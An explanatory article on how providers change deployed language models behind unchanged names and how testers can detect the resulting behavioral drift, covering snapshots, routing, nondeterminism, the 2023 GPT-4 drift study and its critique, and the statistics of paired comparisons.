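# Detecting Behavioral Drift in Deployed Language Models That Are Updated Without Notice

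## What can change behind a model name that stays the same?

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT subscribers a new version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol but kept an earlier version in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its coding product. Both versions had the same name, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release, July or August.

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, determine how probable each continuation is. Most people never have a copy of the weights and instead use the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own software send prompts to a provider and receive text back. An endpoint is one address at which one provider serves one named model. Because the provider runs the machines, it can change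 what it serves there at any time. A silent update is a change that the provider makes without changing the model's name or telling its users. It may lead to behavioral drift, a systematic change over time in how the deployed model responds to the same inputs. OpenAI's August change was not silent, because the company announced it, but users could not have told from the name alone which version they had.

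*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists the people who depend on a model staying the same: developers whose applications may break, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who check a model once and then assume the provider keeps serving it.

### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot is a dated version that the provider says will stay fixed, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias has no date, and the provider may point it to a new version at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, in July 2026 the alias gpt-5.6 pointed to gpt-5.6-sol, which also has no date. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user asked when gpt-4o had begun to point to its August 2024 snapshot, and a reply listed aliases and their current targets.

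According to OpenAI's documentation from the GPT-4o period, each response includes the specific model version that produced it, so developers can check the version afterwards. OpenAI also promised to keep each snapshot usable for at least three months after its successor arrived, so a snapshot protects against drift only temporarily. Moving to the next snapshot brings further drift, which OpenAI classes as "backwards-compatible" even though the same prompt may work differently. Some models have had no snapshot. In *Feature Request*, another forum thread, researchers asked OpenAI for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest so that the model behind their published results would not change.

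### The layers of a deployed system

Providers keep training a model's **weights** after its first release, mostly through post-training, which uses examples and ratings to shape tone, refusals and skill. Users may notice changes in any of these. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API on May 28, 2026 without changing its name. A snapshot protects against changes to the weights better than against other changes, provided that the provider keeps its promise to leave the snapshot unchanged.

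Quantization also alters the weights, by rounding them to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. Users may see no difference on most prompts but get worse answers on a few. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, permits quantized serving by default, according to a MarkTechPost report relayed by the Taiwanese news item *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (商傳媒, 2026). The name of an openly published model identifies its weights but not necessarily the precision at which a host runs them. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, denied that a cheaper o3 in the company's own API was quantized and said that a changed model there would get a new name (quoted in Willison, 2025).

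**Serving software and hardware.** The same weights can run on different graphics processors and with different versions of the software that does the arithmetic. These changes cause small numerical differences, in addition to the variation that occurs even between identical requests. Users usually notice only a change in speed, unless something breaks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 degraded the answers to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. Using a fixed model snapshot doesn't protect against such bugs, because they occur without any change to the weights.

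**Routing.** A router picks one of several models for each request. In Codex, automated monitors look for possible hacking work, and OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that requests which trigger them may go to the older GPT-5.2. False alarms can reroute legitimate programmers' requests. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, says the switch is visible in a product notice and in the model field of the response logs, and adds that repeated flags can divert a whole account. In *Ask HN*, a Hacker News discussion about GPT-5.3-Codex, a log from February 2026 listed gpt-5.2-2025-12-11 as the model that had replied. This was a dated snapshot of the wrong model, since the date fixes the version but the router still chooses which model answers. Quotas can have a similar effect. ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers are moved to a fallback model, GPT-6 Luna, once they have used up their GPT-6 messages,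 and may notice a sudden but temporary drop in quality.

**System prompt.** The software places these instructions before the user's words. Editing them can change tone, length or opinions across a whole product without any training. Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, had three such incidents in 2025; its developer xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A company that calls a model through the API normally writes its own system prompt and can keep it fixed along with a model snapshot, but someone using the app can't.

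**Reasoning effort, memory and tools.** The reasoning effort setting, memory, tools and system prompt make up the harness, the product software around a model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company changed the system prompt, default reasoning effort and memory handling in its coding product Claude Code in spring 2026 but did not change its API.

Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate text a model generates before its answer. Lowering the default makes replies faster but weakens them on hard problems. Memory handling determines which earlier messages, and how much of the model's own earlier reasoning, the software sends back with each new turn. If the software drops too much, the model repeats itself and forgets earlier decisions.

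Faults in tools are easy to mistake for faults in the model. Codex edits files with a tool that takes a description of the lines to change, and if the description is wrong, the harness prompts the model to try again. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, which followed up users' complaints, found cases in which the model deleted the file after a failed edit and created it again. If something interrupts the work between those two steps, the user is left without a file. A snapshot covers none of these three parts of the harness, but a developer who builds the harness and sets the effort level in every request controls them directly.

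### Four questions

People who ask whether a model "has changed" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that nothing has changed has two formal versions. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues write it as θ₀ = θ₁, meaning that the model's parameters are the same at the first and second visits. The 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues instead compares the distributions of responses at the two times, P and Q, and counts the endpoint as unchanged only if P = Q for every prompt. A rewritten system prompt changes the response distribution but not the parameters. An outsider observes only outputs, so a positive result does not identify which part of the system changed. Chauvin and colleagues accept this limitation of their method because any systematic difference can spoil reproducibility and, they argue, providers should disclose it.

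New arithmetic software may shift a probability in the third decimal place without changing the text users read. Conversely, many sensitive tests could miss a change that makes replies shorter, because they examine only the first token, which may stay the same.

Whether an update makes a model worse depends on what the model is used for. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, without renaming it. The update was an improvement for users tired of compliments, but probably not for those with medical questions. OpenAI's release notes, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, gave the aims as more concise answers and less flattery. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026), the average answer length on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 3,361 characters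 to 2,970. The length-adjusted score also fell, from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. OpenAI also reported more factual errors than before the update on all six of its measures, though fewer than with the August model that GPT-6 Luna had replaced.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that the August version gave 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal prompts. Someone who had been using the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol cannot tell from that figure whether the August version, released under the same name, was better.

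A model's success rate can fall because users send harder requests, even if the provider changes nothing. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If four in five requests are easy, it succeeds 82% of the time. If users start attempting harder tasks and only half of their requests are easy, the rate falls to 70%. This is why the definition of behavioral drift requires the same inputs, and why most methods for detecting it start with a fixed set of prompts.

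### Tokens, probabilities and access

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sampling temperature, T, affects how likely the model is to produce each token. If a vocabulary has two tokens with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5, and 0.62 at T = 2. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the higher-scoring token. At higher temperatures, the same prompt produces varied answers, so two different replies are not evidence of an update.

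A logprob is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at T = 1, here about −0.31 for the first token, which has a probability of 0.73. A tester who sees only text needs many samples to estimate that probability, but a single logprob gives it directly, apart from small fluctuations in serving.

A tester with black-box access sees only the returned text. Grey-box access adds some of the logprobs, typically for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues requested logprobs from the endpoints on OpenRouter, and 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned them. White-box access means access to the weights, which is rare outside the provider unless the developer has published them.

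### The language of tests

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which in this field is usually that nothing has changed. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For example, GPT-6 Luna's score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test on mental-health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68, and the newer score had a standard error of about 0.97. If the older score was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, the difference of 3.05 points has a standard error of about 1.4, and the p-value is roughly 0.03. This means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about three times in a hundred. The p-value is not the probability that nothing changed, which also depends on how likely a change was to begin with.

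A tester who reports a change whenever p falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm in about one of every twenty comparisons of an unchanged model. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. With the uncertainty just assumed, the test would detect a true fall of 3 points about 59% of the time, and a fall of 1 point only about 11% of the time. So when a monitor reports no change, the model may be stable, or the test may have too little power to detect the change. Collecting more samples raises power, while a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers power.

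Any detector can miss fewer changes by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse, so researchers compare detectors across all thresholds using the ROC AUC. This is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed case than to a randomly chosen unchanged one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Computing it requires cases whose true answer is known. Chauvin and colleagues made their own by running 1,000 comparisons of each original model with itself and 1,000 with each deliberately altered copy, and they took 0.9 as the mark of good detection. Testers lack known answers for live endpoints, so a high AUC in the laboratory is a reason to trust alarms in the field, but it doesn't measure how often those alarms are right.

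### Who can watch

| Who | What they can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, every other layer, traffic across all users | Whether an answer served the user's purpose, unless the user reports it |
| Company building on the API | Text, the version listed in the response, sometimes logprobs, its own stored prompts and outputs | Weights, numerical precision, hardware, other customers' results |
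| Outside auditor | The same kind of access, across many providers and over long periods | The cause of a change, unless the provider explains it |
| Ordinary user | Text, speed, notices in the product | Usually the system prompt, the temperature and the exact version |

The provider's advantage in detecting changes is smaller than it appears, because the provider has to monitor the right layer to notice them. For example, Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025 went undetected for weeks. A company that uses the API has the best record of its own tasks and can rerun last month's prompts today, although it learns little about anyone else's tasks.

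Auditors can query the same open-weight model at several providers to tell a fault at one host from a change in the model everywhere. For other details, they depend on providers' willingness to share them. After finding suspected changes in mid-2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of the providers. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Ordinary users far outnumber other observers and cover tasks that no test set includes, but few of them keep a fixed set of prompts, and most compare today's answer with what they remember of earlier ones.

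## What did the first longitudinal studies find, and how were they misread?

Researchers ran the early studies of drift on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and even older services that newer models have replaced, so the figures don't show how a current model behaves. The basic design is still in use. Researchers put the same questions to a service on two or more dates and compare the answers.

### Before chatbots

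Before ChatGPT, companies sold access to machine learning models through prediction APIs that return a label, such as the mood of a review, the emotion on a face or the digit spoken in a recording. *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021) tested three commercial APIs on each of 12 standard datasets in April 2020 and again in April 2021. Accuracy moved by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of API and dataset. Each API appears in several combinations, so this does not mean that a third of the APIs changed. The conference version, *How Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022), has the same count.

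Most of the shifts in accuracy were between one and three points, and they went both ways. Amazon's sentiment service improved on three datasets and got worse on a fourth. IBM's speech service lost 7 points on spoken digits, partly because it mistook "four" for "five" more often. Two versions of a service can have the same overall accuracy but make quite different errors, so the researchers compared confusion matrices, which count how often a service returns each label for each true label.

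Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Model ChangeLists*, measured the same problem in six updates from 2020 to 2022, three to image-tagging services and three to language models. They described each update with two numbers, the average change in performance (μ) and the spread of that change across examples (σ). Where every answer is right or wrong, suppose the update corrects a share *a* of the answers and breaks a share *b*. Then

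$$\mu = a-b, \qquad \sigma^2 = a+b-(a-b)^2$$

For Google Cloud Vision, μ was 0.007 and σ was 0.172, which means that about 1.8% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.1% from right to wrong. In total, about 2.9% of answers changed, roughly four times the net gain of 0.7 percentage points. For OpenAI's Text Davinci, a version of GPT-3, the average score on 4,470 questions rose by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but answers improved on 21.2% of the questions and got worse on 14%.

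The team then looked for slices, groups of similar examples on which the old and new versions differed. They found over 100 slices with significant changes. Performance had fallen on 63 of them, even though five of the six updates had raised the average. For example, Google's accuracy at tagging people fell by 17.7 points on black-and-white images, which would matter to a newspaper tagging its archive. The 63 cases prove that such losses occur, but they can't be used to estimate how common the losses are, because the method searches for differences.

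### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Three of the researchers behind the API work then turned to the models behind ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent identical prompts to the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit random variation and left the system prompt at its default. The revised paper covers eight tasks, including these five:

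| Task | Questions | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite? | 1,000 | Correct answers | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 500 | Correct answers | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Easy programming problems | 50 | Code that passes the tests exactly as returned | 52% → 10% | 22% → 2% |
| Sensitive questions | 100 | Direct answers | 21% → 5% | 2% → 8% |
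| Opinion-poll questions | 1,506 | Answers given | 97.6% → 22.1% | Up 2 points |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1² + 3² = 10, which gives 1² + 0² = 1.

The changes on the other three tasks were mostly smaller. GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on a US medical licensing exam, and both models gained about 2 points on 467 visual puzzles. The exception was a set of questions that required searching Wikipedia in several steps, where GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. One reason for its low score in March was that the search software couldn't parse its replies, even when they contained the right answer.

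The length of the replies changed even more than the scores. GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 4 in June on the prime-number questions, and from 2,164 to 10 on the happy-number questions. The prompts asked the model to write out its steps before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning), but in June it nearly always gave only the answer. Its replies to sensitive questions also shrank, from over 600 characters to about 140, while its code replies grew by a fifth.

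Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions in general, so they tested this separately. When they asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June replies did have the brackets, but they capitalized the first letter of the word, which the researchers counted as a failure. Another result is harder to explain by strict marking. When told not to apologize or call itself an AI model, GPT-4 complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June.

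### Why there are two sets of prime-number results

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, reported a much larger drop. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a test of 500 numbers, of which GPT-4 labeled 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June. Confino (2023) put the drop in the headline of a Fortune article, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...*, rounding the figures to 98% and 2%. Futurism took the study as confirmation of complaints users had been making for weeks.

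All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" or zero by always answering "no", without doing any arithmetic. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed this and also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes, and they left out any with a factor below 30 to avoid easy cases. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these prime too, while the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had moved in the opposite direction. In their view, all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and differed only in which answer they favored.

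The revised paper, which cites the critique, adds 500 composite numbers, and its June results match the original ones exactly. Of the 1,000 numbers, GPT-4 correctly called 49.9% composite and wrongly called another 48.8% composite. Half of the numbers were prime, so it recognized only 12 of the 500 primes, or 1.2% of all the numbers. Those 12 primes give the original accuracy of 2.4%, and adding 1.2% to 49.9% gives the revised accuracy of 51.1%.

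The March figure of 84% is harder to explain. If GPT-4 still recognized 97.6% of the primes, it must have been right on about 70% of the composites, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor found that it got almost all of theirs wrong. This is probably because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. Answering "composite" for those endings and "prime" for everything else would score about 84% on this test. GPT-4 may not have used this rule, but its March score is no evidence that it could do better than the rule.

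The two teams also read the March replies differently. Chen and colleagues checked eight by hand and judged the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model often listed the possible divisors and then stated that none divided the number, without testing any. The revised paper includes some replies like this and others that show a division for every candidate, sometimes with mistakes. In one, GPT-4 divided 4,323 by 3, got 1,441, and wrongly reported a remainder.

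### What survives of the study

The revised paper supports the main objection to the code result. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that GPT-4's score fell from 52% to 10% because of formatting. The June version put three backquotes before and after its code, which chat apps use for display but Python can't run. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems (35) and the March version still passed 52% (26). A rough test that treats the two runs as independent gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the improvement is uncertain too. In the revised paper, the programming site LeetCode ran each answer against its tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor's other complaint, that nobody had checked whether the code was correct, doesn't apply to it.

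The study therefore gives no good reason to think that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics or programming, but its behavior did change. When Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the prime-number test, they too found that the June version skipped the steps it was asked for. The programming problems came with an instruction to return only code, and software that passed the reply straight to Python would have worked with the March version and crashed with the June one. Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 was declining, thought the lack of release notes might be more important, because developers were building on a platform that changed without documentation.

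Many readers also overlooked that the study compared two separately labeled snapshots, from March and June, which developers could choose between through the API. The results show that two versions of GPT-4 differed, not that either changed after its release.

### Repeated measurements

Detecting changes in a model that keeps the same name requires asking it the same questions repeatedly. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this almost daily from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 ways, for a total of 12,606 prompts for each of 12 models. This cost $33,482 on top of donated credits. They used APIs because chatbot apps limited the number of questions and adapted their answers to earlier conversations, so the results may not match what voters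 saw in the apps.

The answers were free text, so the team converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 here) that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how far each day's answer was from that model's average answer to the same question. A lasting jump in this distance suggests something changed. Several of the models had no internet access, so news about the campaign could not have caused jumps in their answers.

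The researchers saw three such jumps, on September 3, September 24 and October 2, and could explain only the last, which came when OpenAI moved the alias gpt-4o from its May snapshot to its August one. The September 3 jump is peculiar because it appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers queried as a dated snapshot. Both companies could have updated their models that day, but a change in the researchers' own setup would also explain the jump. They switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3 but report no change that would have affected the other models. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro also showed no jump. Sending the same prompts to a local model with fixed weights would have helped to separate the two explanations.

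The jumps were also small in substance. Before September 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically replied that nobody could accurately predict how men and women would vote. Afterwards, it apologized before giving much the same reply.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, and scored all 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.632, with no upward or downward trend. However, about 20% of the variance followed daily and weekly cycles, which together moved the score by up to 0.139. Someone who tested the model once at a high point and once at a low point could easily mistake the difference for the effect of an update.

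Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers lower output quality to save computing resources when their servers are busy, but they had no data from inside OpenAI. A daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce peaks at periods of 21 and 28 hours, but they found peaks at 21.0 and 30.9 hours. They attribute the mismatch to the limited resolution of their analysis. The study tested only one model on one problem, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

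### Behavior and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's most lasting point was that a model may have a capability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire their capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which companies don't repeat for an existing model. Later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. They therefore expected behavior to vary a lot between versions while capability stayed much the same. They inferred this from how companies built models in 2023 and did not measure it, and the inference is weaker now that later stages of training also add capabilities.

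The best evidence for their view comes from the happy-number test in the revised paper. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the June version of GPT-4 did far worse than the March version. Without that request, it did slightly better, scoring 32.0% against 27.0%. Asking for the steps added 56.6 points in March but only 3.2 in June, when GPT-4 rarely wrote them out. The lower score came with this change in how the model answered, so we can't tell from this test how well the June version would have done if it had written the steps. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability.

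They also conceded that this is little comfort to users, whose prompts stop working in either case. When a score drops, a tester can try to tell the two cases apart by rewording the prompt, stripping the formatting or asking for the steps in another way. If the score recovers, the model still has the capability. A score that stays low is harder to interpret, because the tester may not have found the right prompt.

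## How large must a change be before it can be told from noise?

Before asking why a score dropped, a tester has to know how much it might have moved if the provider had changed nothing. The obvious source of such noise is sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but the scores of most hosted models can still vary without an update.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

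Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Yet multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gives exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against a common explanation for varying answers, which was that graphics processors finish parallel calculations in an unpredictable order.

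A server processes requests together in batches, whose size varies with the number of people using the service. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, split up their sums differently for large and small batches, so other people's requests affect the rounding in each person's answer. The effect is tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text depends on that token.

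Thinking Machines Lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". All 1,000 responses matched when the model ran with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size.

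This consistency makes serving slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and found that each token took 1.6 to 10.3 times as long as usual. Its own method reduced this to 1.04 to 1.17 times, though answers still match only on the same hardware with the same settings. According to *LLM-42* (2026), operators mostly use deterministic serving for debugging and verification. An outsider can't turn it on, and fixing the random seed is no substitute because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

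The amount of noise depends on what the tester compares. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B under three levels of server load. The text of the answer changed on 790 problems (60%) and the final result on 33 (2.5%), but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A tester who compared the texts word for word would have found differences on most problems even though the model had not changed.

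Hardware and software also add noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly on 25,282 benchmark questions. An identical rerun flipped 1.3% of the scores from right to wrong or the reverse. Using one processor instead of eight flipped 2.4%, an older type of processor 2.7%, and different serving software 2.8%. Accuracy did not fall significantly in any of these runs. The effects can be much larger, however. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the serving software moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

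*Same Request, Different Answer* examines caching. Servers often store their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the same text arrives again. This reuse regroups the additions even if the server handles one request at a time. A monitor that keeps sending the same prompts may trigger it on some visits but not others.

### The choice and wording of prompts

Some prompts are much noisier than others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and had another model label each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Over five runs at temperature 0, the label varied on 5% to 12% of the prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it varied on 13% to 24%. Some of this variation came from the grader, which sometimes labeled identical text differently.

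Answers to requests for copyrighted material were the least stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen collected 20 answers to each prompt across four temperatures, and on 89% of the copyright prompts fewer than 16 of the 20 had the same label. This happened on none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Two testers with different prompt sets could therefore measure very different amounts of noise in the same model.

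Wording can matter even more. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried four alternative system prompts on 36 questions about biological research. The refusal rates of three models, from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon, changed by 27 to 87 percentage points, while those of two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 points. Using identical wording in both rounds of testing removes this source of variation, but the result then applies only to that wording.

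### Different prompts for each version

Suppose a model refuses 5% of legitimate requests and an update raises this to 7%. A tester who draws a fresh random set of prompts for each version needs the following number per version:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The z values, from the normal distribution, are 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and 0.84 for 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85. The bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0651 = 0.1126, and the squared difference is 0.0004. This gives n ≈ 2,210 prompts for each rate, or about 4,400 in total.

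Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small changes take many prompts to detect. Telling a 5% rate from a 6% rate takes about 8,200 prompts per version. The starting rate matters too, because rates near 50% vary most from sample to sample. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 770 prompts per version, while detecting a rise from 20% to 22% takes about 6,500.

### The same prompts for both versions

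A tester can detect much smaller changes by giving both versions the same prompts. They will treat most prompts the same way, and these cancel out of the comparison, so only the prompts whose treatment flips are informative. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other by more than chance would allow. If nothing has changed, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction.

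Let *u* be the share of prompts that the old version answers and the new one refuses, and *v* the share that flips the other way. The number of prompts needed is approximately

$$N=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,(u+v)}{(u-v)^2}$$

If *u* is 3% and *v* is 1%, the refusal rate rises by the same two points as before. N is then 7.85 × 0.04 / 0.0004, or about 780 prompts. Sending each prompt to both versions takes roughly 1,570 requests instead of 4,400. A typical result would be 31 flips, 23 toward refusal and 8 away from it. Tossing a fair coin 31 times would give a split at least that uneven about once in a hundred tries.

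The saving in prompts depends on flips being rare. If *u* is 5% and *v* is 3%, the net rise is still two points, but the test needs about 1,570 pairs. If the two versions' answers were unrelated, about 11% of the prompts would flip and pairing would save nothing. This is one reason to test at a low temperature, which reduces the random flips that can hide systematic ones.

Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a decline. In the refusal example, it would need about 620 pairs, but it couldn't detect a fall in refusals, which is also drift. They report that their method can confidently detect accuracy losses of 0.3 points, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. When they compressed the working memory of Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy fell by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. They applied three tests and counted the model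 as worse if any of them gave a p-value below 0.05. By their own bound, the false alarm rate of this rule could be as high as 15%. With that many questions and flips, their main test would detect a true loss of 0.3 points about two times in three.

They also suggest dropping questions that never flip. On a set of 12,032 questions, they ran the unchanged model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set nearly in half but kept 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed models. The shortcut is suited to detecting small losses spread across many questions. It is riskier for refusals, since a new safety rule might affect exactly the prompts that the old version always answered.

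### Why repeated answers are not extra prompts

It is tempting to reach 2,200 by sending 100 prompts 22 times each. But a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the second answer adds little information about how the model treats other prompts. If the tester uses *m* prompts with *k* answers each, and a share ρ of the variance lies between prompts, the effective sample size is

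$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.8, the 2,200 answers give about as much information as 124 independent ones. For a refusal rate of 5%, the standard error is then about 2 percentage points. If the tester treated every answer as independent, they would calculate a standard error of less than 0.5 points and often report false alarms. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this by clustering the answers by prompt.

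The right variable to cluster by depends on the claim. Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. When they clustered by prompt, the 95% confidence interval was 15 to 30. When they clustered by model, it widened to between 6 and 78, because the study covered only 19 models, four of them Anthropic's.

Repeating each question helps more in a paired design, which compares models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise. Pairing removes much of the data noise, and in most of Wang's comparisons, prediction noise was the larger part of what remained. On HumanEval, a set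 of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 with an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Many answers to a single prompt can also show that the model's behavior on that prompt has changed. Chauvin and colleagues do this by repeatedly sending the letter "x" and comparing the logprobs. But the result doesn't estimate how often the model now refuses a medical question.

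### Real changes that nobody would notice

With enough data, a test will detect almost any difference, even a trivial one. Suppose an update raises the probability of a token from 0.730 to 0.731. A tester who sees only text would need about 3.1 million replies from each version to detect this with 80% power. A tester who can see logprobs, and finds that they fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.01, would need only about 840 readings from each. No reader could notice the change, yet the p-value might be as small as one from a serious fault. A p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change, so it can't show whether the change matters.

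The remedy is to decide beforehand how much change is acceptable, based on how the model is used. A company might, for example, accept a change of one percentage point in the refusal rate in either direction. The tester then calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true changes that the data don't rule out at the 5% level, and compares the whole range with this tolerance.

| 95% interval for the change in refusals | Has the rate changed? | Is the change larger than 1 point? |
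|---|---|---|
| −1.5 to 2.5 points | Unclear | Unclear |
| −0.4 to 0.6 points | Unclear | No |
| 0.2 to 0.6 points | Yes | No |
| 0.6 to 3.4 points | Yes | Unclear |
| 1.3 to 2.7 points | Yes | Yes |

The paired example with 780 prompts gives an interval of about 0.6 to 3.4 points, which establishes a change but doesn't show that it exceeds the tolerance. An 80% chance of showing that would require about 3,100 prompts. Declaring an update harmless also requires enough data for the whole interval to fit inside the tolerance.

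In their field study, Chauvin and colleagues used a rule that works partly like a tolerance. They reported a change only if the average shift in logprobs was far larger than the endpoint's usual fluctuations and also greater than 1.0. A shift of 1.0 means that a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. This rule filters out tiny shifts, but the size of a logprob shift doesn't directly measure anything a user would care about.

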